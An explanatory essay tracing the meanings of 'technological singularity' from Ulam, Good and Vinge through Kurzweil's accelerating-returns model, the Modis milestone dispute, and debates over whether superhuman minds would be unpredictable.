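# What "the singularity" means: accelerating change, event horizon and intelligence explosion

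## Where the word came from and how its meaning shifted

A technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which advances in technology, especially machine intelligence, would change human life so much that past experience would no longer be a useful guide to the future. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. People who use the term agree on little beyond this rough description. Some mean a general acceleration of technology, others a date beyond which nobody can predict what will happen, and others a machine that redesigns itself. As a result, two people can argue about the singularity at length only because they mean different things by it.

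The word came out of mathematics and physics, where it has older and narrower meanings.

### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no defined value or stops behaving smoothly. The usual example is 1/x. It equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero from above. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined.

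A function can have a singularity at a point where its value is finite. The absolute-value function |x| equals zero at x = 0, but mathematicians count that point as a singularity because the graph has a sharp corner there. A quantity that doubles every year soon traces a very steep curve, but it is finite on every date, so the curve has no singularity.

Functions of complex numbers can have singularities of different severity. The function 1/z has a pole at zero, which means its absolute value grows without bound as z approaches zero from any direction. An essential singularity is more severe, because the function approaches no limit near it, finite or infinite. The standard example is e^(1/z), which takes every complex value except zero infinitely often within any distance of z = 0, however small. The earliest text to apply the word to technology uses the phrase "essential singularity".

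In physics, a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in spacetime's geometry or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). Physicists have no fully satisfactory strict definition, but the most widely accepted criterion is the existence of a path that ends, so that a particle following it would run out of spacetime after a finite time. The curvature of spacetime may grow without limit along that path. A typical black hole has a singularity at its centre.

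The event horizon is a boundary in spacetime from beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer, according to Wikipedia's *Event horizon*, which credits the term to the physicist Wolfgang Rindler in the 1950s. General relativity breaks down at the singularity but still works at the horizon. An astronaut falling into a large enough black hole could cross the horizon without noticing anything special, though observers outside could not see past it. Writers who borrowed the black hole as an image of the future have drawn on both the singularity and the horizon, often without saying which they meant.

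### Ulam and von Neumann

The earliest text that writers on the singularity cite is an obituary of John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and early computers and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalls an undated conversation with him about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in the way people live. Ulam writes that humanity seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not continue in its familiar form.

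It isn't clear whose phrase that is. In the sentence just before, Ulam uses quotation marks to report von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, but the singularity sentence has none. The typed first draft, in the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), has the same sentence, also without quotation marks, so an editor didn't remove them. Ulam sent that draft to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957, warning that he had written it in haste.

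The metaphor would have come naturally to either man. On the next page Ulam says, in his own voice, that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his view of the future by "a sort of analytic continuation" ("analytic prolongation" in the draft). Analytic continuation is a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and it comes from the same branch of mathematics as "essential singularity". But Ulam also recalls, directly after the singularity sentence, that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", and the phrase looks like one. The documents don't establish which man chose it. They show only that Ulam described a conversation with von Neumann in these terms in print in 1958.

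Later writers have been less careful. Williams's review in *Philosophy Now*, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, states as fact that von Neumann first applied the word to technology.

The conversation was about acceleration, whoever chose the words. In his sentence, Ulam doesn't mention thinking machines or claim that the future is unknowable. He writes only that human affairs could not go on as before, and a person might foresee that kind of change quite clearly.

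### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of a machine that improves machines developed separately, under another name. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), an essay for a collection of scientific speculations, the British statistician I. J. Good imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He wrote that at that stage there would be "an explosive development in science", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than anything before in any science. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which Good drafted in April 1963 and revised in May 1964, treated the idea more fully. It is the source of the phrase "intelligence explosion", his name for what follows once a machine can design better machines than people can. The word "singularity" does not appear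 in the 1962 essay or in the 1965 passage that introduced the phrase.

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), a science fiction writer who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, brought the word to a wide audience. He said in a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, that he first used "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*, which is the earliest citation in the dictionary's entry. Vinge calls the piece his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" on his web page *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In it, he argued that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then reach a turning point as "impenetrable" as the tangled space-time in the middle of a black hole.

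So Vinge pointed at the centre of the black hole, where the theory fails, but his word for it, "impenetrable", suits the horizon just as well. He was complaining partly as a science fiction writer. He wrote that the singularity made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. He used this problem in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). According to the SF Encyclopedia, a device that suspends time lets the story skip the period in which humanity's Singularity apparently took place.

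Vinge (1993) gives his fullest statement of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a March 1993 symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute, which NASA published in the proceedings. He defines the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his account, the cause is the creation of minds greater than human, by computers or by other routes, and the main consequence is that nobody before the event can say what comes after it. He quotes Good on the intelligence explosion and Ulam on the conversation with von Neumann. He correctly introduces the second quotation as Ulam's paraphrase, but a few lines later he remarks that "Von Neumann even uses the term singularity". He adds that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of normal progress.

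Vinge's essay gives the Singularity two essences, a kind of mind and a process. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", he writes, but later, discussing how the Singularity might fail to happen, he refers to "the intellectual runaway which is the essence of the Singularity". The essay also opens with a third theme, the acceleration of technology over the century. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) that Vinge's essay uses several meanings and that many later writers combine them as well.

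By then other people had begun to use the word for acceleration alone. In Marc Stiegler's story "The Gentle Seduction", which *Analog* printed in April 1989, a character describes Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort of keeping up will overwhelm us. The character credits Vinge with the idea but leaves out superhuman minds, the part Vinge cared about most.

The best-known version of that sense comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In the first chapter, which the Kurzweil Library reproduces, he defines the Singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is "irreversibly transformed". The Singularity is now a period rather than a point, and is defined by the pace of change. Vinge used the black hole to represent what we can't see, but Kurzweil uses it to represent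 a pull we can already feel. He writes that the coming Singularity is already transforming every institution, much as matter speeds up and changes its pattern while falling toward an event horizon.

In April 2011 a *New Yorker* piece, another of the dictionary's citations, explained what Kurzweil calls the Singularity as the moment when artificial intelligence becomes at least as strong as humankind. That is closer to Vinge's definition than to the one in Kurzweil's own first chapter.

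### Yudkowsky's account of the drift

In December 1999, Michael Swaine, a columnist in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, described the Singularity as rapid change, with graphs of computing power shooting upward and prediction breaking down as a result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected in a letter that the magazine published in March 2000. In it, he tried to record the word's history while its meaning was still changing. He reposted the letter to a mailing list in 2001, and that copy, *The True Name of the Singularity*, preserves the text.

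Yudkowsky describes the word's meaning as going in a circle. "Singularity" first refers to a mathematical function going to infinity, then to the centre of a black hole. Vinge borrows it for the breakdown of our understanding once minds greater than ours exist. Other people then try to calculate when the Singularity will arrive. One method, matching the growth of computer power to an estimate of the brain's, gave 2035. Still others speculate, half-seriously, that progress afterwards becomes infinite. If computing speed doubles every two years and the researchers are computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three. (Even an infinite number of these doublings would take only four years in total.) Eventually people combine the date calculations with the idea of infinite progress, and "Singularity" comes to mean any futuristic graph that goes to infinity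 for any reason. Yudkowsky's example is a curve of world population that becomes infinite in 2029 and has nothing to do with intelligence.

This account comes from a participant who wanted the word to mean "the rise of greater-than-human intelligence" and the resulting failure of prediction. He counted himself among the half-serious speculators. Only some of the steps in his account hold up against the older texts.

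Yudkowsky is right that Vinge referred to the centre of a black hole. The passage he quotes doesn't mention one, but Vinge's 1983 *Omni* piece does. He is wrong about the first use, which he attributes to a passage in Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers*. The SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* dates that collection to 1987, four years after *Omni*. More seriously, he leaves out Ulam, whose 1958 text already used "singularity" with "ever accelerating progress". The meaning that Yudkowsky treats as a later corruption is therefore the oldest one on paper, though it would be fair to call it a departure from Vinge's.

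Yudkowsky also oversimplifies the order of events. Vinge himself estimated a date in 1993, whereas Yudkowsky says that other people calculated dates after Vinge had supplied the term. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence mainly because computer hardware was steadily improving, and he said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Good had described the feedback loop in 1962, and Vinge made it part of the Singularity itself, but the letter presents it as speculation about what would follow.

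A thread on the mailing list gives evidence of the last step, the return to infinity. One member wrote that he had misunderstood the term until he saw Yudkowsky's definition, which was based on machines overtaking people in intelligence, and that he wasn't sure a runaway would automatically follow. Newstrom (2001) replied on 30 July 2001 in *What is the singularity?*, recalling an earlier and "more generic" meaning, in which any exponential curve soon turns almost vertical and nobody can predict what lies beyond the wall. His list of possible causes included artificial intelligence, runaway nanotechnology and the advent of a true religion. He wondered whether he was having false memories. Yudkowsky reposted his letter in the same thread less than two hours later. Newstrom's recollection shows that this more generic sense was in circulation and that at least one person thought it was the original.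 It differs slightly from Ulam's, since Ulam wrote of acceleration and not of a vertical wall. The mathematics is also wrong, because an exponential curve never becomes vertical.

The surviving texts look less like a circle than like a few ideas that shared a word early on, with different writers dropping different parts. Sandberg's survey puts most of the usage into three major groups, and these are the three senses that the rest of the discussion needs:

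- Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and speeds up, in its strong form along curves smooth enough to allow dated forecasts.
- The event horizon, which some authors call the prediction horizon, is the claim that the creation of minds smarter than ours limits what we can foresee or understand.
- The intelligence explosion is the claim that minds able to improve minds would start a feedback loop that ends far above human intelligence.

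## Singularity as accelerating change

Accelerating change is the oldest of the three senses in print and the most quantified. Yudkowsky (2007), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, called its modest version the core claim and concluded from it that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. He called the version with smooth curves and dated forecasts, including a date for human-level AI, the strong claim. He named Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart as advocates.

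In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil argues that people mistakenly expect roughly as much change in the next decade as in the last, because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. His best example is the human genome. In 1990, as he tells it in *The Singularity Is Near*, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and they doubted a plan to finish the job in fifteen years. At a constant pace it would have taken 10,000 years, but if the yearly output doubles every year, it takes between thirteen and fourteen. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

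### The law of accelerating returns

Anyone can pick a success story afterwards, so Kurzweil also needs a reason to expect the doubling. He calls his reason the law of accelerating returns. In the 2001 essay it goes roughly like this:

1. An evolutionary process builds each stage with the methods that the previous stage produced. Better methods lead to still better ones sooner, so the rate of progress rises exponentially.
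2. The returns of the process, such as its speed or its power per dollar, rise exponentially too.
3. As a process becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of growth, in which the exponential rate itself rises exponentially.
4. Biological evolution is a process of this kind. Technology is another, and it continues the first.
5. A particular approach, or paradigm, gives exponential growth until it runs out of potential. A new paradigm then takes over and the growth continues.

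In the last step of his argument, Kurzweil answers the usual objection that exponential growth always ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent, for example, multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil agrees that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he thinks technology as a whole is a chain of S-curves, each starting as the one before it flattens.

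Kurzweil's main evidence is a plot of the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. They used five kinds of hardware in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Speed per dollar kept rising through all four changes of hardware. Kurzweil therefore counts Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as only the fifth paradigm. He expected it to end by 2019 at the latest and three-dimensional circuits to replace it.

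This is good evidence that computing did not stall when one kind of hardware reached its limits, but weaker evidence for a law. Four changeovers in one industry don't show that a successor will always be ready, and the five steps don't determine when one will arrive. Kurzweil replies that an evolutionary process hardly runs out of resources, because each stage provides better tools for the next and a changing environment keeps creating new options. He accepts that matter and energy limit computation, but puts that limit a couple of centuries away.

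John Smart makes the same reply on a larger scale. In *What is the Singularity?* (2001), he calls the S-curve argument "astonishingly irrelevant" to the growth of information processing, because processing keeps moving to new physical bases. In his account, it began with atoms and molecules, then moved to genes, neurons, ideas that people pass on, and finally machines. Each base needed less matter, energy, space and time for a given computation than the one before, a trend Smart calls MEST compression. If every new base needs less of these resources, a shortage of materials need not stop the growth.

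Smart reported estimates that the rate of change would become "effectively instantaneous" to present-day humans between 20 and 140 years after 2001. That range is too wide to support the strong claim. He gives a direction and a sequence for the change but no equation, and he doesn't measure the resources a computation uses in a gene compared with a neuron. It is hard to say what observation would count against his view.

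### Kurzweil's model

Kurzweil does have equations. The clearest version is in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book. V is the power of computation per unit cost, W is the world's knowledge about designing and building computers, and t is time. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. With simpler names for his constants:

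V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at time zero. V grows at the same rate.

Growth of this kind has a fixed doubling time, and Kurzweil's data did not. By his figures, computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He therefore adds N, the resources that people devote to computation, and assumes that N grows exponentially by itself, as N = N₀e^(gt). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both N and V:

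dW/dt = bNV = abN₀e^(gt)W

Dividing by W gives the growth rate of knowledge, abN₀e^(gt), which rises exponentially. Integrating from time zero gives

W = W₀ exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, an exponential function inside another one. The appendix prints the same result, apart from a constant factor.

Sandberg's survey instead gives W as proportional to exp(Ct²), which is neither a double exponential nor a solution to the equation. Its growth rate, 2Ct, rises by the same amount every year, so it would be correct only if the resources N grew linearly. The mistake seems to come from Kurzweil's 2001 essay, which raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t. This puts t² in the exponent, but Kurzweil calls it a double exponential.

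Suppose knowledge starts out growing at 10% a year, compounded continuously. If the rate stays there, knowledge is 55 times greater after forty years. If the rate rises in a straight line, gaining ten percentage points every decade, knowledge is about 160,000 times greater. If the rate doubles every decade, which makes the growth double exponential, knowledge is about 2.5 billion times greater.

The assumption about N alone produces the second level of growth. Sandberg asks why these resources should grow independently of knowledge, when more knowledge would presumably enrich the economy and so increase them. The equations also make the growth of knowledge depend only on computers, although human designers did nearly all the work in the decades from which Kurzweil takes his data. The algebra correctly derives what follows if tools improve tools in this way, but only data can show whether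 they do.

### A period dated to 2045

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of exponential growth. He adds that growth rates stay finite, that the curve has no mathematical break, and that only people with unenhanced minds would experience a rupture. But where an exponential curve seems to turn upward depends on how one draws the axes, so he needs another way to choose a date.

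Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, dates the singularity to 2045 because he expects the nonbiological intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He may have derived this figure from numbers in the appendix. He assumes that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains perform 10^26, and he expects $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2049. The world was already spending about $1 trillion a year on computation, which is a billion times $1,000, so one year's spending would then buy a billion times the capacity of the human race.

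That lands within a few years of 2045, but it doesn't explain why a factor of a billion matters. Kurzweil chose that threshold and read the date off the curve. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts finds it unclear why a particular event should happen at that level of hardware, or why the developments he predicts for the early 2030s would not already be disruptive enough.

Accelerating change does not require the future to become unknowable, and the dated forecasts would lose much of their point if it did. Kurzweil admits that nobody can predict which company or technical standard will win, but he compares technology to a gas. Physicists can use the laws of thermodynamics to predict the behaviour of the whole gas very reliably, even though predicting the path of one molecule is essentially impossible. He also uses the image of an event horizon and says we find it hard to see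 past this one. But he thinks we can draw conclusions about life after 2045, just as physicists draw conclusions about the inside of a black hole without visiting it. Smart also rejects the view that later events must be incomprehensible, although he expects that people who stay purely biological will not meaningfully understand a world run by computers.

The gas comparison is weaker than it looks because companies, unlike molecules, can know about the trend and try to follow it. The 2001 essay mentions a suggestion by Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals". Kurzweil disagrees. But if Isaac was even partly right, the curve was smooth because companies were trying to stay on it, and it would last only as long as they could afford to keep up.

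### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) still predicts the singularity for 2045. He also stands by his 1999 forecast that a machine will pass a strict Turing test in 2029, meaning that judges who chat with it by text won't be able to tell it from a person. He repeats that "singularity" is a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

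In 2005 Kurzweil defined the singularity as a period of extremely fast change, but in 2024 he describes it as an event that fast change leads to. In this event, people merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers in the cloud, which expands their intelligence millions of times. He is also more cautious about the aftermath. He writes that the metaphor captures "our inability to comprehend" such a shift with our present intelligence, and that we can't say with confidence what life will be like afterwards. This brings him closer to Vinge, except that he expects people to enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt.

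His numbers have changed too. In 2005 he wrote that the power of information technology was doubling about every year. In 2024 he put the doubling time for the price-performance of computing at about sixteen months, and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out. The formula he fitted to twentieth-century machines in the 2001 essay implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023. That is about twenty times the gain he reported, a large gap even though the two series may not compare exactly the same kinds of machine.

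So growth continued rapidly, but the doubling time got longer, whereas the third step of the law required it to get shorter. The graph in the 2024 introduction shows the trend from 1939 to 2023 as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth. In 2001 Kurzweil had stressed that his line curved upward. Eighteen more years of exponential growth are still a success for someone who forecast it in public. They support the strong claim for computing hardware but count against the double exponential.

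### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil also makes claims about progress in general, which, unlike computing power, has no unit. He holds that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. A fixed doubling time of ten years gives closer to 15,000, but in 2001 he added that the acceleration is itself speeding up. To test a claim like this, someone has to list the turning points of history and measure the gaps between them.

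Before Kurzweil's book came out, Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, had already collected thirteen sets of evolutionary milestones running from the big bang to the present in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* explains that he assumed all the milestones were equally important and defined each one's complexity as its importance divided by the time until the next. Milestones that follow each other quickly therefore count as bigger jumps in complexity.

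Modis then fitted an exponential curve and a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. Sandberg writes the logistic as dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge and K is its upper limit. While X is small, K − X is close to K and growth is nearly exponential. Growth is fastest when X reaches half of K, and it fades out as X approaches K. Modis preferred the logistic, citing the quality of the fits and "common sense", and concluded that complexity had already reached its maximum rate of growth, which puts the present near the midpoint of the curve.

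Kurzweil read the same material as continuing acceleration. In *The Singularity Is Near* he plots fifteen lists of key events, two of them by Modis, and 28 "canonical milestones" that Modis made by merging similar events from different lists. The horizontal axis shows how long ago an event happened, the vertical axis shows the time to the next event, and both are logarithmic. The points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. Kurzweil's 2001 essay already says that the rate of paradigm shifts doubles every ten years, and Modis's paper came out a year later, so Sandberg can't be right to imply that Kurzweil got the figure from Modis's data.

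In 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked Modis and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis recalls that he once thought he had discovered the subject. He then found that a growing "cult" had formed around it, and kept away because its members sounded unscientific. By Sandberg's account, Modis criticized Kurzweil's methods and disputed both the independence of the data and the general assumption that technological growth accelerates.

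Kurzweil's own charts support the objection about independence. The canonical milestones summarize the other lists, so the fact that they show the same trend is not new evidence. Most of those lists come from sources such as Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which probably relied on much the same scholarship.

Kurzweil replies in the book that the line doesn't depend on his own selection of events, because people with different criteria produced lists with the same trend, and their disagreements only make the line thicker. This addresses random error but not a bias that all the list-makers share. Sandberg describes one such bias, which arises because we have more data about recent times and events close to us may seem more dramatic.

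A shared bias of this kind could produce the whole chart. Life began nearly four billion years ago, and Kurzweil puts the next event, the appearance of cells, two billion years later. The personal computer was about thirty years old when he wrote, and he puts the World Wide Web fourteen years after it. In both cases the gap is about half the age of the earlier event. Anyone who remembers one great event for each halving of the distance to the present will get that pattern, and a scholar who made such a list in 1500 would have found history speeding up toward 1500. Real acceleration would also produce a straight line, so we can't tell from the chart which is the cause. Kurzweil has better evidence in measured quantities, such as how many calculations a dollar bought in a given year, because these don't depend on which events people remember. He says the book has more than forty graphs of such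 measures.

*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that Modis's data fit either the first half of a logistic curve or a run-up to a singularity. The two curves are almost identical at first and separate only as the logistic nears its midpoint, which is where Modis thinks we are. The choice between them therefore depends on the last few milestones, whose importance is hardest to judge. The latest milestone has no complexity value yet, because that value depends on the date of the next one.

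Other selections give different answers. Sandberg lists several, including Gerald Hawkins's formula for "mindsteps" in human thought, which uses five data points and converges on 2053. D. J. LePoire's logistic fit to the history of physics is centred on 1925, which would mean that physics progressed fastest a century ago.

Modis made dated forecasts from both an exponential and a logistic curve. Revisiting them with twenty more years of data, he reports that the exponential fit predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. The logistic fit put the next one around 2033. But Modis himself decides whether a milestone has appeared. Kurzweil's 2024 book cites smartphones and social media, which hardly existed in 2005, as evidence of acceleration, and a reader who agrees with him could easily count one of them as the 2008 milestone.

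Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, uses a shorter list of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire. He adds AI as the latest, ranks it about as important as the Internet, and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. Part of the shift from 2033 may come from the change of list, which shows how much the forecast depends on the milestones chosen. Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, again fits the milestones with a logistic pattern and suggests that the rise in novelty may soon begin to slow. He had first said 24 years earlier that novelty was growing at its fastest.

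## Singularity as a limit on prediction

Kurzweil and Modis interpret the curve of progress differently, but both use it to forecast the middle of this century. Vinge started from much the same hardware trends, but his event horizon claim is that forecasting stops working once the important decisions are made by beings whose thoughts the forecaster can't reproduce.

### The novelist's problem

Vinge encountered this difficulty as a fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" appeared in *Analog* in March 1966. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (Vinge, 2005) describes the story's hero as a chimpanzee raised to human-level intelligence, the first subject of an experiment in amplifying intelligence. A human author can write that character. But if technology can do this for a chimpanzee, it can presumably do something similar for a person, whose thoughts would then be beyond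 what any human author could invent.

In the passage from *True Names and Other Dangers* that Yudkowsky quoted in his letter, Vinge wrote that writers face this problem whenever they consider intelligences greater than our own. He described their arrival as a singularity at which extrapolation would stop working and people would need "new models", and added that we would then no longer understand the world. These two statements don't quite agree, because new models would give us a different understanding of the world rather than none.

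In his 1993 essay, Vinge extends the complaint to writers of "hard" science fiction in general, who try to tell specific stories about what technology may do. More and more, he says, these writers "felt an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their wildest ideas millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future. Even an empire within one solar system seemed to require characters who were no longer human.

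Vinge put this most strongly in an interview for *Wired*, where he said he calls the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point" (Kelly, 1995, *Singular Visionary*). In the same interview, he suggested that we see no sign of alien civilizations because they have become too weird for anyone to interact with. Elsewhere he compared us to goldfish, which are "permanently clueless" about the human world and would stay so however long they watched it. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he called events after the singularity "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm" (Vinge, 2007).

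All these comparisons assume what Vinge, in the 1993 essay, calls "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better than ours in some way beyond speed. He distinguishes it from "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, and asks whether a thousand years of life as a dog, run at high speed, would ever add up to one human insight. People would find it hard to keep up with a fast human mind, but they could follow its reasoning if they had enough time, so it would not put them in the position of the goldfish.

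### The argument from chess

Writers' failure to imagine something is weak evidence that nobody could. Yudkowsky's 2007 post gives the claim a firmer basis, using the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could make that move themselves, so they would have to play chess at its level. Yudkowsky uses this argument to support the strong claim that a future with smarter-than-human minds is absolutely unpredictable. He also gives a weaker core claim, that such minds will make the future different in kind and much stranger than most science fiction.

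Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a general proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
4. So the supposition in the first step is false.

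The proof rules out only a predictor who is right every time. Many individual moves are still easy to predict. A beginner can guess that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and when a player in check has only one legal reply, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. Yampolskiy accepts this, and defines unpredictability as our inability to predict specific actions "precisely and consistently". He says that statistical predictions can still beat chance.

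The second step also assumes that the person works unaided and in time. Someone with a copy of Deep Blue could run it to find its next move without playing chess well. And if the superior mind is only weakly superhuman, a person might reach the same decision a century late. The delay would make the answer useless as a forecast, but it would not show any difference in the quality of thought. The conclusion is still substantial. If a mind makes better decisions than we do in every area, and we have no machine that can do the same work in advance, we will not be able to list its decisions beforehand.

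### The 1998 symposium

Vinge's claim got its most thorough examination in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organized a discussion of it, mostly among people who shared Vinge's interest in the subject. Hanson thought that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test any part of it, so he limited this one to Vinge's version. Hanson (1998) says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered them. I. J. Good and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but were not among the thirteen. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a discussion on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. An anthology later reprinted eight of the comments under the same title (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013).

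Vinge found the responses unusual because this group mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable. People in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind.

Hanson rejected the comparison between humans trying to understand a superhuman mind and a goldfish trying to understand humans. The comparison assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale, and that no creature can understand another ranked well above it. Hanson instead thought there was a threshold in the capacity for abstract thought. Animals have impressive specific skills but very little ability to abstract from their experience, whereas human language can express claims of almost any kind. A goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it can't understand anything abstractly. A mind that has crossed the threshold can grasp the general nature of other minds,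 including more capable ones, if it knows enough about minds in general. New kinds of mind might require new concepts, but he saw little reason to think those concepts would be impossible to explain to us. He expected our view of the future to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than end abruptly at some point.

Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, made a similar point with computers. A universal Turing machine is an idealized computer that can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, and many people seem able to work like one by following rules on paper. If so, a greater mind would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. That difference is large, but much smaller than the difference between any computer and a wristwatch.

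The problem is the condition "given enough time and memory". A machine with 4 kilobytes of memory can't in practice run a program that needs 16 megabytes, and a person who would need ten thousand years to work through an explanation doesn't understand it in any useful sense. Hanson's partial answer was that groups of people already understand things that no single member does. Groups help with memory, since a thousand people can each hold part of an explanation, but they help less if the explanation is a long chain of steps that someone has to follow in order.

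### Prediction without understanding

Hal Finney, whom Hanson had invited, argued on the mailing list that a mind can often predict what it does not understand. He pointed out that insects probably don't understand anything, so we can learn little about creatures that do from the common claim that we will be to posthumans as insects are to us. To make the comparison exact, he suggested that in place of understanding an insect has a model of the world, built into its behaviour by evolution, and he asked how well that model handles people.

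Finney thought insects' models of humans worked reasonably well. Butterflies avoid large animals, which is a sound policy because some of the humans who approach them want to catch them. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived in human company for a very long time. These insects' models don't cover human politics or music, but they work well enough on the matters that concern the insects. Finney concluded that we too might predict simple things about posthumans, at the level we can understand, while most of their mental life remained closed to us.

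Finney's examples are better than his conclusion. A butterfly's rule about large animals works on humans only as long as humans behave like other large animals. The rule fails where human intelligence has produced something new, such as insecticide or motorways, which can kill the butterfly. Finney did show that a lesser mind can make some correct predictions about a greater one, but it may miss the predictions it most needs.

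The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned what "unpredictable" means. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. A future is fully unpredictable only if we have no grounds for thinking one possibility more likely than another. Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to describe the world after superintelligence this way, because we can at least rule some things out. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts available since the 1920s and no knowledge of future technology. That limit will apply to a superintelligence too. Nielsen admitted that such constraints are arguably not the interesting ones, and he wasn't sure how much anyone could say about future politics or economies.

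### Bostrom on steering and values

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to including unpredictability in the definition. In *Re: Black Goo*, written a year before the symposium, Bostrom (1997) pointed out that if the singularity is defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless, it is relative to the observer and does not happen for anyone who can predict something meaningful about what comes afterwards. He suggested calling that concept "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the upheaval itself. In his 1998 comment, he split Vinge's idea into separate claims and doubted unpredictability the most.

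He pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means both that we know little about the world after the singularity and that nobody can find out more. If that were true, we would have no reason to try to bring the singularity about in a desirable way, because we could not tell how any present action would affect the result.

This doesn't show that the claim is false, but it does show that nobody can consistently hold it and also give advice. Vinge does give advice in his 1993 essay. He asks whether people can guide events so as to survive, and says that we are free to set initial conditions that make the outcome "less inimical". He compares the process to an avalanche and warns that the right nudge may not be clear. Even in giving that warning, he assumes that some nudges are better than others and that we have some chance of telling which.

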